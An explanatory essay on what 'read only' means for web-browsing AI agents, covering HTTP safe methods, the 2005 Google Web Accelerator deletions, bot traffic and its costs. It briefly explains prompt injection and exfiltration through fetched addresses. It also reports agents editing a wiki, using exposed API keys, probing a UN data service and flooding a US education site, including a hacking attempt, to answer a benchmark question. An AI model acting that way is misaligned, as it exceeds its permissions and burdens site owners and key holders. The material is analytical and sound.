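# What "read only" means for AI agents that browse the web

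## What happens when an agent fetches a web page

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page or filling in a form, and ordinary software carries them out. Some agents have "read only" access to the web, meaning they may look things up but not post, buy, edit or delete. The phrase comes from computer files, where its meaning is fairly clear. A program that opens a file for reading gets a copy of the contents and leaves the original unchanged.

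To fetch a web page, an agent sends a request to someone else's computer, the server, and waits for a response. The request follows the Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), and *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022) sets out the current standard. It notes that many servers treat a web address as the path of a file and send back a copy of that file. But a server can also run a program with the request as input and send back the output. A request can therefore set off more or less anything, and whether a fetch is "only reading" depends on what the server does before it answers.

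### One fetch, step by step

To fetch the page at example.com, an agent's computer first asks a name server for the numerical address that goes with that name. In the example in *Populating the page*, from Mozilla's web developer documentation site MDN, the address is 93.184.216.34. The agent's computer will probably keep the address for next time. It then connects to the web server at that address and agrees on encryption with it, which takes two or three round trips depending on the version of the encryption protocol. By this point a name server has already handled a question about example.com, but the web server hasn't sent any of the page.

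The agent then sends the request, which has a method, an address, some headers (short labelled lines of extra information) and sometimes a body, which holds data for the server to work on. Fielding and colleagues give a short example that uses the method GET and an address pointing to a file called hello.txt. Its headers give the name and version of the program that sent it, the host being requested, and the languages the user prefers, English and Māori. The server's response starts with the status code 200, which means success. It then gives the date, the server software and the time the file last changed, followed by 51 bytes of text that begin "Hello World!"

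GET and POST are the two most common HTTP methods. A client uses GET to request the current version of whatever an address points to. It uses POST to send data for the server to process, such as the fields of a form, a message for a bulletin board, or a new entry for a record. The HTTP standard classes GET as a "safe" method, meaning that the client neither requests nor expects a change on the server. But a GET request can still send data. When someone submits a search form that uses GET, the browser puts the search words in the address it sends to the server.

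The most important header for an agent is the one that carries cookies. HTTP doesn't link one request to the next, so a server recognises a returning visitor by sending the browser a cookie, which MDN's *Using HTTP cookies* defines as a small piece of data that the browser may store and send back to the same server with later requests. When a user logs in, the server checks the password and creates a new cookie, which the browser then sends in place of the password. Anyone who has a copy of that cookie can pass as the user. Educated Guesswork's *Understanding The Web Security Model, Part III*, an essay on how browsers keep sites apart, treats the cookie as a second password that the site creates and the browser stores.

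The server's program processes the request, but the agent can't see what it does. Fielding and colleagues explain that HTTP hides how a service works, so a standard for HTTP can define the form of a message, the intent behind it and the behaviour expected of its recipient, but not what occurs behind the interface. The agent gets a response. If the program also wrote to a database, sent an e-mail or placed an order, the response may not mention it.

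A program that needs only the text is finished at this point, but a browser goes on to request the other files the page uses. The very small sample page in MDN's walkthrough refers to a stylesheet, an image and two scripts (small programs that run inside the browser). The browser requests all four without anybody clicking, so one visit makes five requests. It scans ahead in the code, so some of these downloads begin before it has worked through the lines that refer to them. The sample also contains an ordinary link, but the browser doesn't request the linked page until somebody follows it. Real pages make many more requests. http.dev's *HTTP Request*, a reference page for developers, puts a single page load at dozens.

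Many of those requests go to separate hosts, which often serve the page's fonts, images, advertisements and visitor measurement. Each host needs its own name lookup. The companies that run these hosts are third parties, meaning they are neither the agent nor the site it reads. Once a script arrives, it runs, and it can send further requests or fill in a form and submit it as soon as the page loads. A script from an outside server has the same powers over the page as one from the site itself.

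### Fetch tools and browser-driving agents

How much of this sequence an agent sets off depends on how it is built, and two designs sit far apart.

A fetch tool retrieves one document and passes its text to the model. For example, Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* explains that Claude picks an address and Anthropic's servers retrieve the full text of the page or PDF. The tool doesn't support pages that scripts assemble in the browser. In *Key Findings for Claude’s Web Fetch Tool, Claude-interpreted*, the user rhyannonjoy describes fetching a long programming tutorial and getting back a title, a preview notice and a menu placeholder. The instructions for Python, Java and the rest were missing because a script would have had to add them. The same limitation keeps scripts from counting visitors and fetching advertisements. Anthropic's tool also keeps copies of what it retrieves, so some fetches may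 never reach the site.

A browser-driving agent operates a real browser, loading images, running scripts, scrolling, clicking and typing. If the user has already logged in to a mail account, a shop or a bank in that browser, the agent's requests to those sites can carry the user's cookies. In the older web design that Educated Guesswork describes, the browser sent a site's cookie with every request to that site, even a request for an image embedded in another site's page. Security engineers call this ambient authority, meaning that the browser's requests carry the user's authority automatically, without anyone deciding to use it.

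People were exploiting ambient authority long before there were AI agents. Suppose a user logs in to an online shop and then visits a malicious page with a hidden form that makes the browser send the shop a purchase request. The browser includes the user's cookie, the request looks just like one from the shop's own page, and the shop processes the order. Shops defend against this by putting a random token in their own pages and rejecting any order that arrives without it, since the attacker can't know the token. Browsers have also begun to withhold cookies from many requests that start from another site.

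An AI agent is also exposed to prompt injection, which is text that somebody places in a page or document to make an agent follow that person's instructions instead of the user's. The shop's token does little to prevent this, because an agent that follows the injected instructions can go to the shop's real page and press the real button, which sends the correct token with the order. An agent with only a fetch tool can be misled by the same text. It can't press buttons, but it can still send information out by including it in an address it fetches. For this reason, Anthropic warns against using its fetch tool where the model handles untrusted input alongside sensitive data.

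### Where something can change

State is anything a system stores that can change from one request to the next, such as the text of a page, a counter, a log, a saved copy, or an account balance. A state-changing read is a request that someone sends to get information but that also changes state at the site or at a third party. A fetch can change state in four places.

When an agent fetches a web page, the request can change data on the site's server. Most servers add a line to an access log for every response they send. Some also increase a visit counter, and a badly built one may alter the page itself.

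When the browser requests an advertisement or a measurement script from a third party's server, that company can record the visit, and sometimes an advertiser is billed. The person who asked the agent to read an article has probably never heard of these companies.

A request often passes through other machines on its way to the site, and any of them may keep a cache, a store of earlier responses. If one of them has a usable copy of the page, it returns that copy and the site never receives the request. Otherwise, the fetch may leave a new copy in a cache, and the next reader gets that copy instead of a new one from the site.

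A mistake is likely to do the most harm in the user's own account. Opening a message in webmail usually marks it as read, and viewing an item in a shop may add it to the customer's browsing history. With a login cookie in the browser, a single bad request can spend the user's money. The account is also data on the site's server, but it deserves separate treatment because the agent's user bears the consequences and a fetch without a cookie normally can't affect it.

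### Read only, relative to what?

With so many places for a change to happen, the bare question "did this request change anything?" nearly always gets the answer yes, which makes it useless as a rule. A better question names the thing that has to stay the same. Call it the protected state, P: the part of the world's state that the author of a read-only rule wants left alone. Then:

> A request is read-only relative to P if P ends up the same as it would have been without the request.

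Let P₁ be the protected state P at some moment after the request, and let P₀ be what P would have been at that same moment if nobody had sent the request and everything else had run as before. The request is read-only relative to P when P₁ = P₀.

Whether a fetch changed anything depends on what would have happened without the request, so comparing the world before and after the fetch can give the wrong answer. Suppose an editor corrects a typo in an article while an agent is fetching it. The text changes, but not because of the agent. A before-and-after check can also miss a real effect, and this error is harder to spot. Suppose a ticket site holds a seat for ten minutes whenever somebody opens its page, and another customer would have bought the seat in that time. The seat is unsold both before and after the fetch, but the fetch prevented the sale. Nobody can observe what would have happened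 without the request. The operator of a server can often work it out, but an agent sees only the response and mostly has to guess.

Suppose an agent fetches a newspaper article from a page that also contains an advertisement and a measurement script. If P is the text of the article, the fetch is read-only, at least on any sensibly built site. If P also includes the site's access log, the fetch is not read-only, because it adds a line to the log. The exception is when a cache answers the request and the site's log stays unchanged, which the agent can't always detect. If P is the measurement company's records, the fetch is read-only when the agent uses a fetch tool that runs no scripts, but not when it drives a browser, because the script then adds an entry. If P is the list of articles a subscriber has read, the answer depends on whether the request included the subscriber's cookie.

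In all of these cases, the fetch leaves the article's text unchanged but usually changes the log, so "read only" has no definite meaning until someone specifies P, the set of things a request must not change. The larger P is, the fewer requests qualify. If P is empty, every request is read-only, including one that drains a bank account, but if P is the whole world, none is, since even a request that a nearby cache answers leaves some trace in the machines that carried it. For a rule to be useful, someone has to choose a P between these extremes.

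Whoever decides whether an agent's requests are read only also has to decide whether to judge them one at a time or all together. Fielding and colleagues mention that a server's log might fill its storage and bring the server down. One fetch adds a line to the log and leaves the page still available, but enough fetches could take it offline, even though each one looks like reading.

Web engineers are familiar with the idea of tying "read only" to a named object. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the body that publishes the internet's technical standards, proposes a request method for searches too long to fit in an address. The draft calls the method safe "with regard to the resource identified by the request URI", meaning the thing at that address, but it also allows the server to create additional resources while it works out the answer. Its choice of P is therefore narrow,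 covering only the resource at that address.

A read-only rule can also leave P unspoken and define a read by something easier to check or to state. Five definitions are worth keeping apart:

- By method, a request is a read if it uses GET or another method meant for fetching, whatever the server then does with it.
- By intent, a request is a read if the sender neither asks for a change nor expects one.
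- By effect, a request is a read if the protected state really does come out the same, whatever the method and whatever anybody intended.
- By information sent out, a request is a read if it gives the receiving server nothing that the user would want to keep private.
- By label, a request is a read if the developer of the tool or website has declared it to be one.

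## The HTTP standard's "safe" requests and the 2005 Google Web Accelerator

HTTP defines a read-only request by intent. A method is "safe" if the client, the program that sends the request, neither asks for nor expects a change on the server. Section 9.2.1 of the IETF standard *HTTP Semantics* (RFC 9110) lists GET as safe, along with HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, three less common methods that ask for information about a page or a connection. POST isn't on the list, and neither are PUT and DELETE, which replace or remove whatever is at an address.

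People often shorten this definition in a way that changes it. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)* begins by calling a method safe if it "doesn't alter the state of the server". Hardly any request would meet that definition if it were taken literally, because most servers log every response, and MDN goes on to allow for logs and statistics. A definition based on what happens on the server would also be of little use to the client, which has to pick a method before it sends anything and can't see what the server's program will do. The IETF made "safe" depend on what the client asks for, because the client controls that.

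The server therefore remains free to do other things when it receives a GET request, even harmful ones. The IETF gives two examples. A server can record the request in its access log, even if the log fills up. A click on an advertisement will often charge the advertiser's account, but the request still counts as safe because the person who clicked asked only for a web page. The IETF reasons that the client can't be held accountable for behaviour it didn't request.

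Responsibility falls instead on whoever runs the site. Some addresses select an action, as in the IETF's example "page?do=delete", a pattern common in web-based editing software. If the action is unsafe, the owner of the address must disable it for requests that use a safe method. Otherwise, programs that fetch every address they find, for instance to build a search index, will trigger the action. The distinction between safe and unsafe methods exists largely so that such programs can work unattended without causing harm. It also lets a browser restrict the automatic use of unsafe methods when it handles untrusted content. An AI agent handles similar content when it reads a stranger's web page.

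### Safe and idempotent

"Safe" is easy to confuse with "idempotent", a term from mathematics for an operation that has the same result whether you do it once or many times. If s is the state of the server and f(s) is the state the client asks for, a request is safe when f(s) = s, because the client asks for no change. A request is idempotent when f(f(s)) = f(s), because asking twice has the same result as asking once. Both properties cover only what the client asks for, so a server can still log each request separately.

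Fetching an article with GET is safe and therefore idempotent. Removing a draft with DELETE is idempotent but not safe, because the first request removes the draft and repeating it changes nothing further. Posting a comment with POST is usually neither, since five requests may leave five comments.

| Method | What the client asks for | Safe | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GET | The current version of a page | Yes | Yes |
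| HEAD | The headers only, without the page | Yes | Yes |
| OPTIONS | What the address supports | Yes | Yes |
| TRACE | A test of the route to the server | Yes | Yes |
| PUT | Replacement of what is at the address | No | Yes |
| DELETE | Removal of what is at the address | No | Yes |
| POST | Processing of the data in the body | No guarantee | No guarantee |

Idempotence matters when a connection breaks before the response arrives. A client can repeat a DELETE, but it shouldn't automatically repeat a POST unless it can tell that the repeat is harmless or that the first attempt never took effect. Idempotence doesn't help with a read-only rule, because the first DELETE can already remove data.

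### Links that deleted things

In May 2005 some web developers discovered what happens when a site breaks the rule about addresses that select an action. Google had just released Web Accelerator, a program that people installed on their computers to make browsing faster. It fetched linked pages in advance so that they would already be there when the user clicked.

37signals, a company that made web applications, described what happened to its users in a blog post, Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005). A few users of its application Backpack had reported that their pages were "disappearing". The company eventually traced the losses to the accelerator, which was following links with labels like "delete this". Following an ordinary link sends a GET request, and the application carried out the deletion when it received that request. A pop-up asked users to confirm, but it depended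 on a script in the browser, and the accelerator fetched the link's address without running the script. The login page didn't help either, because the accelerator ran on the user's own computer and sent its requests as the logged-in user.

In the comments, Jacob Bøtter wrote that the accelerator had deleted important leads from his company's database that morning. Another commenter said he couldn't use his webmail because the program kept following the "sign out" link. The trade publication eWeek reported that a few users had complained about deleted accounts on Backpack and on Basecamp, another 37signals product. These few reports don't show how common the losses were.

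It is also unclear how the accelerator chose which links to fetch. 37signals wrote that it was in effect clicking every link on a page, but one commenter tried it on the delete links in several of his own applications and lost nothing. Others thought, from Google's help page, that it fetched only links that a site had specially marked, but some commenters found in their server logs that it fetched ordinary links too. Two commenters found that resting the mouse on a link could trigger a fetch, one of them after about half a second. If that is right, "every link" was an exaggeration, and the commenter who lost nothing may not have rested his mouse on a delete link. The accelerator would still have been dangerous, because someone moving the mouse down a list of notes can easily pause over a delete link.

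37signals protected its users by blocking the accelerator's advance requests, which a header identified as such. One commenter pointed out that this only works against programs that send such a header, and the next one might not. On 8 May another commenter reported that Google had removed the download link, but the programmer Ian Bicking complained in *Google at it again* that a later release had made the problem worse.

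### Who was at fault?

Most of the argument was about one phrase in RFC 2616, the version of the HTTP standard that developers were quoting at the time. It says that GET and HEAD "SHOULD NOT have the significance of taking an action other than retrieval". Google's defenders thought this settled the matter. Sivonen, a contributor to a web standards mailing list, called links with side effects "objectively wrong" and thought Google was free to follow them. In the comments at Signal v. Noise, Bill de hÓra argued that a developer who puts an action behind a GET is accountable for the consequences, and that an application the accelerator could break arguably had a security flaw already. He had a point, because, as other commenters noted, a hostile page could embed the address of a delete link as if it were an image, and a visitor's browser would then send the request even without the accelerator.

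In *Fighting RFCs with RFCs*, the web developer Simon Willison (2005) read the same phrase differently, pointing out that "SHOULD NOT" has a defined meaning in internet standards that leaves room for valid exceptions. David Heinemeier Hansson (DHH), a programmer at 37signals, thought he had one. Search engines' crawlers couldn't get past a login page, so many developers had assumed that only humans would click links behind it. The accelerator fetched those links automatically, and developers got no warning. In *Google's Accelerator in need of a recall*, published on his own site, DHH compared the program to a faulty car.

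Developers also had a practical excuse. A plain link couldn't send a POST, so a correct "delete" control needed a form. HTML didn't allow one form inside another, which made it awkward to put a separate delete button on each row of a page that was already one big form. Sivonen replied that the difference in appearance was useful, because users expect a link to open a page and know that a button may do something. An answer to him on the mailing list, under the subject *A thought*, described the trouble with forms and added that Google used such links itself.

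Bicking argued that Google had paid attention to HTTP but not to the web as it existed. He wrote that the danger had occurred to him as soon as he heard about prefetching. Mozilla's browser already fetched pages in advance, but only when a site's developers requested it.

It seems fair to say that the developers broke the standard and that Google was careless anyway. Willison's exception was weak, because a login page keeps out strangers' programs but not a program that the user has installed. But a site's breach of the standard doesn't make it reasonable to release software that will predictably delete people's work, and the users who lost pages had done nothing wrong.

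The current standard is stricter on site owners. It replaces the old "SHOULD NOT" with a "MUST" for anyone whose addresses select unsafe actions, and it lists prefetching among the cases where such addresses will cause problems because software sends GET requests automatically. Willison's argument would no longer work. But developers can still ignore the requirement, and an agent can't tell from an address whether the site's developer followed it.

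### When the client can read the link

The accelerator processed a link's address without interpreting words like "delete this", so it makes sense to say that it neither requested nor expected a deletion, even if its designers might have foreseen one. An AI agent, by contrast, has usually read the page before it follows a link. Suppose an agent is looking something up on a company's internal site and finds a link labelled "Delete this page", with an address that ends in "do=delete". If it follows the link with a GET, is it excused under the standard?

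Read literally, the HTTP standard applies "safe" to methods, not to individual requests. GET is therefore safe no matter who uses it or what they know, and if a GET request deletes a page, the site's owner has broken the rule.

But the IETF excuses the client because the client didn't request the extra behaviour. An agent that follows a link in order to delete a page has requested the deletion, even though the request is formally a GET, so the excuse no longer applies. The same goes for an agent that saves a change to a wiki by fetching an address, as OpenAI agents did on a German programming wiki.

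The definition is harder to apply to an agent that foresees a change but doesn't want it. Such an agent might follow a delete link only to see what comes next, assuming that somebody can restore the page. Or it might open a link in an email to read the page behind it, even though the label says that the link will unsubscribe the user. The definition requires that the client doesn't "expect" a change. If "expect" meant "predict", no well-informed client could send a safe request, because anyone who knows how servers work can predict that the server will log the request. People who click on advertisements can also often predict that an advertising account will be charged, and the IETF counts that request as safe.

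So what makes a log line different from a deleted page? The most plausible answer is harm. In the next sentence of section 9.2.1, the IETF adds that "reasonable use" of a safe method shouldn't be expected to cause harm, loss of property or an unusual burden on the server. An ordinary log line does none of these things, and a deleted page is a loss. This suggests a stricter version of the intent-based definition for clients that can read:

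> A request is a read if its sender isn't trying to change anything and has read nothing that gives it good reason to expect a harmful change.

The IETF already lets a client's knowledge override the default for a method. A client may automatically repeat a POST if it knows that the request is safe for that particular address. The IETF doesn't say that a client's knowledge can also make a GET unacceptable to send, but that would be a small step from the rule for POST.

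The words "good reason" are there so that an agent can't escape blame by paying no attention. An agent that has the link's label in front of it should count as having read the label.

The stricter version still has two weaknesses. First, labels can be false. If a hostile author writes "View details" over an address that deletes a page, an agent that trusts the label is blameless, but the page is still gone, so the protected state P from the first section has changed regardless of intent. Second, outsiders can't check intent. A server may receive the same GET from the accelerator, from a misled agent and from an agent that meant to delete the page. The agent's written reasoning may give some evidence of what it expected, but a network filter examines only the request.

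An intent-based definition therefore helps in deciding who is to blame and gives an agent a sensible instruction to follow, but it does little for someone who wants a guarantee that their pages won't be deleted.

### Searches sent by POST

A GET-only rule would have let through every deletion the accelerator caused, and it also blocks some requests that change nothing. Its appeal is that a filter can check a request's method.

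The IETF's specification of the QUERY method gives the example of a client that wants up to ten items from a feed that match the word "foo", sorted by publication date. With GET, the whole search goes into the address, "/feed?q=foo&limit=10&sort=-published". With POST, the address is just "/feed" and the search goes into the body. The server can do the same work and send back the same list in both cases, but a GET-only rule blocks the POST request.

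Sites have decent reasons to use POST for searches. A long query may not fit in an address, and the sender often can't know the limit, because a request can pass through many systems with their own limits (the HTTP standard recommends support for at least 8,000 bytes). Some kinds of data are also awkward to write as an address. Addresses are also more likely than request bodies to be logged, and they can be bookmarked, which is a problem if the search is for the symptoms of a disease. The IETF's main HTTP standard mentions POST as a way to keep sensitive search terms out of the address. So a GET-only agent may be unable to use a site's search box because the site was careful about privacy.

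A filter can't easily correct this mistake, because a POST that searches a catalogue can look much like a POST that places an order. The IETF notes that telling them apart takes specific knowledge of the server and the address in question.

### The QUERY method

A QUERY request carries the question in its body, as a POST request does, but the method is defined as safe and idempotent. Programs between the client and the server can therefore store the response for reuse, and the client can resend the request after a broken connection. A server can use the Accept-Query header to show that it supports QUERY and which formats it accepts.

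The draft described in the first section was published as RFC 10008 on 15 June 2026, according to the IETF's record. It is a Proposed Standard, the first formal level for an internet standard. InfoQ's *IETF Publishes RFC 10008, Adding the QUERY Method for Safe Requests* (2026) calls QUERY the first new standard HTTP method since PATCH in 2010. Bortzmeyer, a French writer on internet standards, dates the first draft to 2015 and mentions several interruptions since.

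Publication doesn't mean that an agent can use QUERY on most sites. Bortzmeyer knew of no browser that supported it, and he found that curl, a common command-line program for sending requests, dropped the body, which contains the question, when a server redirected it to another address. Each site also has to add support on its own server, and a site whose POST search already works has no urgent reason to do so.

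For QUERY, as for GET, the IETF defines safety by what the client requests and expects, so a badly built server could still delete a page in response to a QUERY, as Backpack did in response to a GET. The new method lets a client state that a request with a body only asks for information. A filter that permits every method on the official list of safe methods can let QUERY through, but one that permits GET by name will block it until somebody changes the rule. Until a site adopts QUERY, an agent that has to use a search that works only by POST needs an exception for that address, and whoever grants the exception has to find out what a POST there does.

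## Visit counters, analytics, caches and server load

Backpack lost pages because its developers had broken the HTTP standard. But a site that follows the standard still changes when somebody reads it, and the standard allows side effects such as log entries and advertising charges. If "read only" is defined by effect, these side effects matter if they fall within the protected state, so readers need to know how large they are and who bears them.

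### What one page view changes

The table lists what a visit can change when someone uses an ordinary browser to open a newspaper article with advertisements. A "plain fetch" is a single request for the page's text, without scripts or images, which is roughly what a fetch tool sends.

| What changes | Who stores it | Does a plain fetch change it? | Who could lose by it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | The site or its hosting company | Yes, unless a cache answers | The site, if the log fills its storage |
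| Visit counter | The site | Yes if the server counts, no if a script does | Anyone who takes the number for human interest |
| "Most read" ranking | The site | Depends on the counter behind it | Authors whose articles drop down the list |
| Analytics record | A measurement company | Usually not | The site, if it plans around wrong figures |
| Advertising impression (one showing of an advertisement) | An advertising company | Usually not | An advertiser that pays although nobody saw the advertisement |
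| Paid click | An advertising company | Only if the agent fetches the advertisement's link | The advertiser |
| Cache entry | A company that stores copies between the site and its readers | Yes, if the cache has no usable copy | The next reader, if the new copy pushes out a page they wanted |
| Metered quota | The site, or a company that sells it capacity | Yes | Whoever pays the bill or shares the allowance |

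An agent that drives a browser can change everything in the table. A plain fetch doesn't run the page's scripts, but the site's own server does much the same work to serve the page, so a site that counts visitors by script can be busy serving agents that never appear in its figures. *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline* (Weinberg, 2025), a report on online museum and library collections, found that most collections didn't recognise bot traffic until it affected their online presence, and that analytics tools are poorly suited to counting bots.

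The link in a pay-per-click advertisement usually goes first to the advertising company, which records the click and then sends the browser on to the advertiser's page. An agent that fetches every link on a page may therefore register a click even if it runs no scripts. Advertising companies try not to count clicks they recognise as automated, but an agent can't tell whether they have counted its own.

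A site may pay its hosting company for the data it sends out, so each fetch adds a tiny amount to the bill. A data service may also give each user a quota and track it with an access key, a kind of password for programs. *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that agents collected keys left exposed online and used them to fetch public crime statistics from an FBI site. If a service counts requests by key, a stranger's fetches use up the owner's quota.

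### A page with fifty readers

Suppose a page about a small town's flood defences gets 50 human visits a day, and the server adds one to a counter for each request. A company then sets 400 agents to work on a question that the page answers. Each agent fetches the page twice, perhaps once to find a figure and once to check it. At the end of the day the counter shows

50 + (400 × 2) = 850,

which is 17 times the human figure. No single agent did much. Each one added 2 to the count, about 0.2% of the total, and the server's response told it nothing about the other 399.

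If h is the number of human visits and a is the number of automated fetches, the counter overstates human visits by a factor of 1 + a/h. On a page with 50,000 human visits a day, the same 800 fetches would add 1.6% to the count, and probably nobody would notice. The distortion is largest on pages that few people read, and an agent doing research often needs those pages.

If a fetch counts as read-only when the error in the visit counter stays within a tolerance, its status depends on how many other automated fetches came before it, which the agent sending it doesn't know. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and the correct count for the day is 50. The first two automated fetches pass, because they bring the error to 2% and then 4%. The third fails because it brings the error to 6%, although it is the same request as the first.

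It also matters what the counter is for. If 400 people had each asked an agent about the flood defences, then 450 people wanted the information that day, and the count of 850 is less than twice the true figure. If the company was only testing its agents, only the original 50 people wanted the information. The server's log may look the same in both cases.

Some real cases are more extreme than the invented page. PatronView's *99% of My Website Traffic Is Bots* (2026) reports 214 page loads by bots for each one by a human on a donor database with 1.5 million pages. Amazon's AI search crawler alone read 117,000 pages a day before the site's owner blocked it. These are the owner's own figures for a single site, and a huge collection of obscure pages is likely to attract more bots than most sites do. For the web as a whole, Benjamin's *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (2026) gives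 a much lower share, based on data from the vendor 51Degrees, which also found that visits from AI bots had grown by more than 60% in a year.

Most such figures concern crawlers, which collect pages in bulk to train language models or build search indexes, rather than agents, which fetch pages to complete a user's task. Wildani and Ahmad report in *Why we're rethinking cache for the AI era* that crawlers account for 80% of the AI bot traffic that identifies itself to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. The figures are therefore good evidence of how bulk automated reading affects a site, but weaker evidence of how much automated reading comes from agents.

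### Why a bot's page view costs more

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, Wikidata (a database of facts) and Wikimedia Commons (a collection of images and other media), has published some of the most useful measurements. Its April 2025 post was reprinted in The Signpost (2025), a newspaper for Wikipedia's editors. While moving some systems, the foundation's engineers noticed that only a fraction of the traffic that was most expensive to serve from its main data centres came from software that ran scripts as browsers do. They looked more closely and found that bots accounted for at least 65% of that traffic but only about 35% of page views.

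Bots accounted for 65% of the expensive traffic but 35% of the page views, a ratio of about 1.86, while the ratio for people was about 0.54 (35% to 65%). Per page view, bots therefore accounted for about 3.4 times as much expensive traffic as people. This figure is rough because bots also download media files and use services that don't count as page views.

Caches explain most of the gap. Wikimedia keeps copies of popular pages in data centres near its readers. If a thousand people look up the same article, the main data centre may have to supply it only once, because a cache can answer the other 999 requests. But it may have to supply every page when a crawler requests a thousand articles that nobody has opened lately. According to *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a slide presentation for an internet standards meeting, caches often answer human requests, while bot requests are more likely to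 reach the main data centre because crawlers visit any address they find. Selena Deckelmann, Wikimedia's head of technology, similarly said in Marketplace's *When an AI internet search competes against a human internet search* (2025) that crawlers "just look at everything", regardless of what people are interested in at that moment.

Human readers can also put a heavy load on servers. After the announcement of Pope Leo XIV in May 2025, many people read the same article while editors kept updating it. Each update made the cached copies out of date, so the caches had to fetch the page again.

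The extra load from bots matters most when human traffic surges. When former US President Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, some Wikipedia pages loaded slowly for about an hour. Engadget's *Wikipedia is struggling with voracious AI bot crawlers* links the delay to a rush to watch a video of Carter's debate with Ronald Reagan. Wikimedia's systems should have handled the rush easily, but bots were already using much of the spare capacity. Wikimedia's bandwidth use for media downloads had grown by 50% since January 2024, and the organization blamed AI crawlers for the growth.

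In October 2026, Wikimedia repeated the 65% and 50% figures as measurements from 2025. In March 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation's *Quo Vadis, Crawlers?* reported that the foundation was blocking or slowing about a quarter of all automated requests, up to billions a day, because they came from crawlers that broke its rules. The foundation was also introducing limits on how fast programs could use its data services, with higher limits for programs that identify themselves well.

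*Creepy crawlies* (Ryabitsev, 2026) gives a newer figure for server load, from the service that hosts the source code of the Linux operating system. Scrapers kept 14 processor cores across five servers permanently busy turning recorded code changes into web pages, which took more processor time than all legitimate use of the service. Linux has about 1.48 million recorded changes, and the service hosts about 922 copies of the project. If each change has an address in each copy, that makes nearly 1.4 billion addresses for largely the same material, and Ryabitsev puts the number of valid addresses at several billion. A cache helps little because a crawler may never request the same address twice.

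Anyone can download the code's whole history with one command, which puts far less load on the servers. One program can therefore create much more work for the site than another while getting the same information. Neither changes the code, so a read-only rule that protects only the content treats them alike.

### Correcting the counters

An inflated counter may seem harmless if somebody can correct it later. Wikimedia has tried, and its experience isn't very encouraging.

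Around May 2025, the Wikimedia Foundation saw unusually high traffic that looked human and came mostly from Brazil. It improved its bot detection and applied the new rules to its data for March to August 2025. Much of the extra traffic in May and June turned out to come from bots designed to escape detection. After the Foundation reclassified those visits, human page views over the most recent months were about 8% below the same months of 2024. Its *اتجاهات جديدة في استخدام ويكيبيديا* (2026), the Arabic version of a post from October 2025, is the source for these details.

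A year later, in *The New Era of Wikimedia Traffic* (November 2026), the Wikimedia Foundation maintained that human readership was falling but declined to give a yearly figure. In late June it had introduced a better detection system called KAPOW, which classified more visits as automated instead of human. The Foundation regularly deletes its detailed logs to protect readers' privacy, so it can't apply KAPOW to visits more than 90 days old. When its human count drops from one year to the next, it can't be sure how much of the drop comes from people leaving and how much from better detection.

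It could have kept the logs to make the correction possible, but that would have given every reader somewhat less privacy, which doesn't seem worth it. If the protected state includes a reliable record of how many people read Wikipedia, automated visits have permanently damaged part of it, even though they left every article unchanged.

A fetch distorts a visit count less if the site can recognise that it came from an agent. If the 400 agents on the flood page had named themselves in their request headers, the site could have subtracted 800 from 850 and recovered the 50. Many scrapers instead copy the identity of an ordinary browser and route their requests through people's home internet connections, using networks that can span hundreds of millions of addresses. An agent that drives a real browser is similarly hard to recognise, even though no deception is intended. It would help if such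 agents identified themselves, but their operators have a reason to avoid this, because some sites would then block them.

### The UN and US government data sites

The cases of 2026 involve agents, or what appear to be agents, and all of them concern information that was already public.

UNCTADstat is the statistics site of the UN Conference on Trade and Development. In *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields*, Rowan H-J (2026) counted more than 16,500 scans of its data service between 13 April and 19 June 2026, or about 243 a day. The scans went through Urlquery, a public service that opens a web address in a browser, runs the page's scripts and keeps a report. The UN's server therefore received visits from Urlquery's browser, and Urlquery stored more than 16,500 new reports. Rowan H-J infers from the scans that someone wanted data on topics such as food trade and countries'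 productive capacity, probably to answer questions from a training or testing exercise.

He considers it highly likely that OpenAI's agents were responsible. On 6 June, two scans requested particular URLs on the UN site, and 40 minutes after the second, somebody created a page on a small public wiki listing exactly those URLs. He writes that OpenAI had confirmed its agents were active on several wikis, including this one. The wiki's logs showed that the page and other activity related to the UN site came from 54 IP addresses, all belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Of these, 45 had also been used to edit another wiki during the confirmed activity. Some of the scans also carried labels such as "CHATGPTTEST1" and "OAI_META_1312".

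The labels prove little by themselves, since anyone can put "CHATGPT" in an address. The overlap of 45 out of 54 is stronger evidence, even though Azure rents its network addresses to many customers, but it only identifies whoever used the wiki. Linking that user to the scans depends on the matching list of UN addresses and the timing, so the attribution is strong for 6 June and somewhat weaker for the other 67 days.

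OpenAI hasn't confirmed the allegation. According to Hale (2026), in *OpenAI agents allegedly scanned a UN data hub over 16,000 times*, the company told the Wall Street Journal that it was reviewing the findings and had offered the UN a briefing. Fakti's *OpenAI AI agents bombarded UN website with 16,000 queries* also reports a statement OpenAI gave TechCrunch about this kind of activity more generally. OpenAI said it had found some overlap with misbehaviour it had already investigated. It said it was prioritising the most serious incidents and extending its work to lower-risk cases, such as sending too many queries to a site. Fakti found no confirmation that data was stolen or UN systems were breached.

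The count at the US Department of Education was much higher. Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* that on 17 June 2026, agents made more than 200,000 requests to its site for civil rights statistics about schools. That averages more than two requests a second over the day. The requests went through Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive, which recorded them. Most looked up ordinary statistics, but they included a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. More than 10,000 carried a tag beginning with "oai".

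Cable and colleagues also found what the agents were probably looking for. The requests match a question from DeepSearchQA, a published test of how well AI systems find information online. It asks which of four US states had the highest ratio of school counsellors to students reported as victims of racial harassment, which requires two numbers for each state, eight in all. Many agents may have been working on the same question, and they had to discover how the site numbered its surveys and states. Even so, 200,000 requests is a lot for eight numbers, and the answer was useful only as a test result.

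A spokesperson for the department reported no impact on its services. Cable and colleagues found a smaller case at Library and Archives Canada, with 899 archived requests on two days, but they don't confidently attribute that case to OpenAI.

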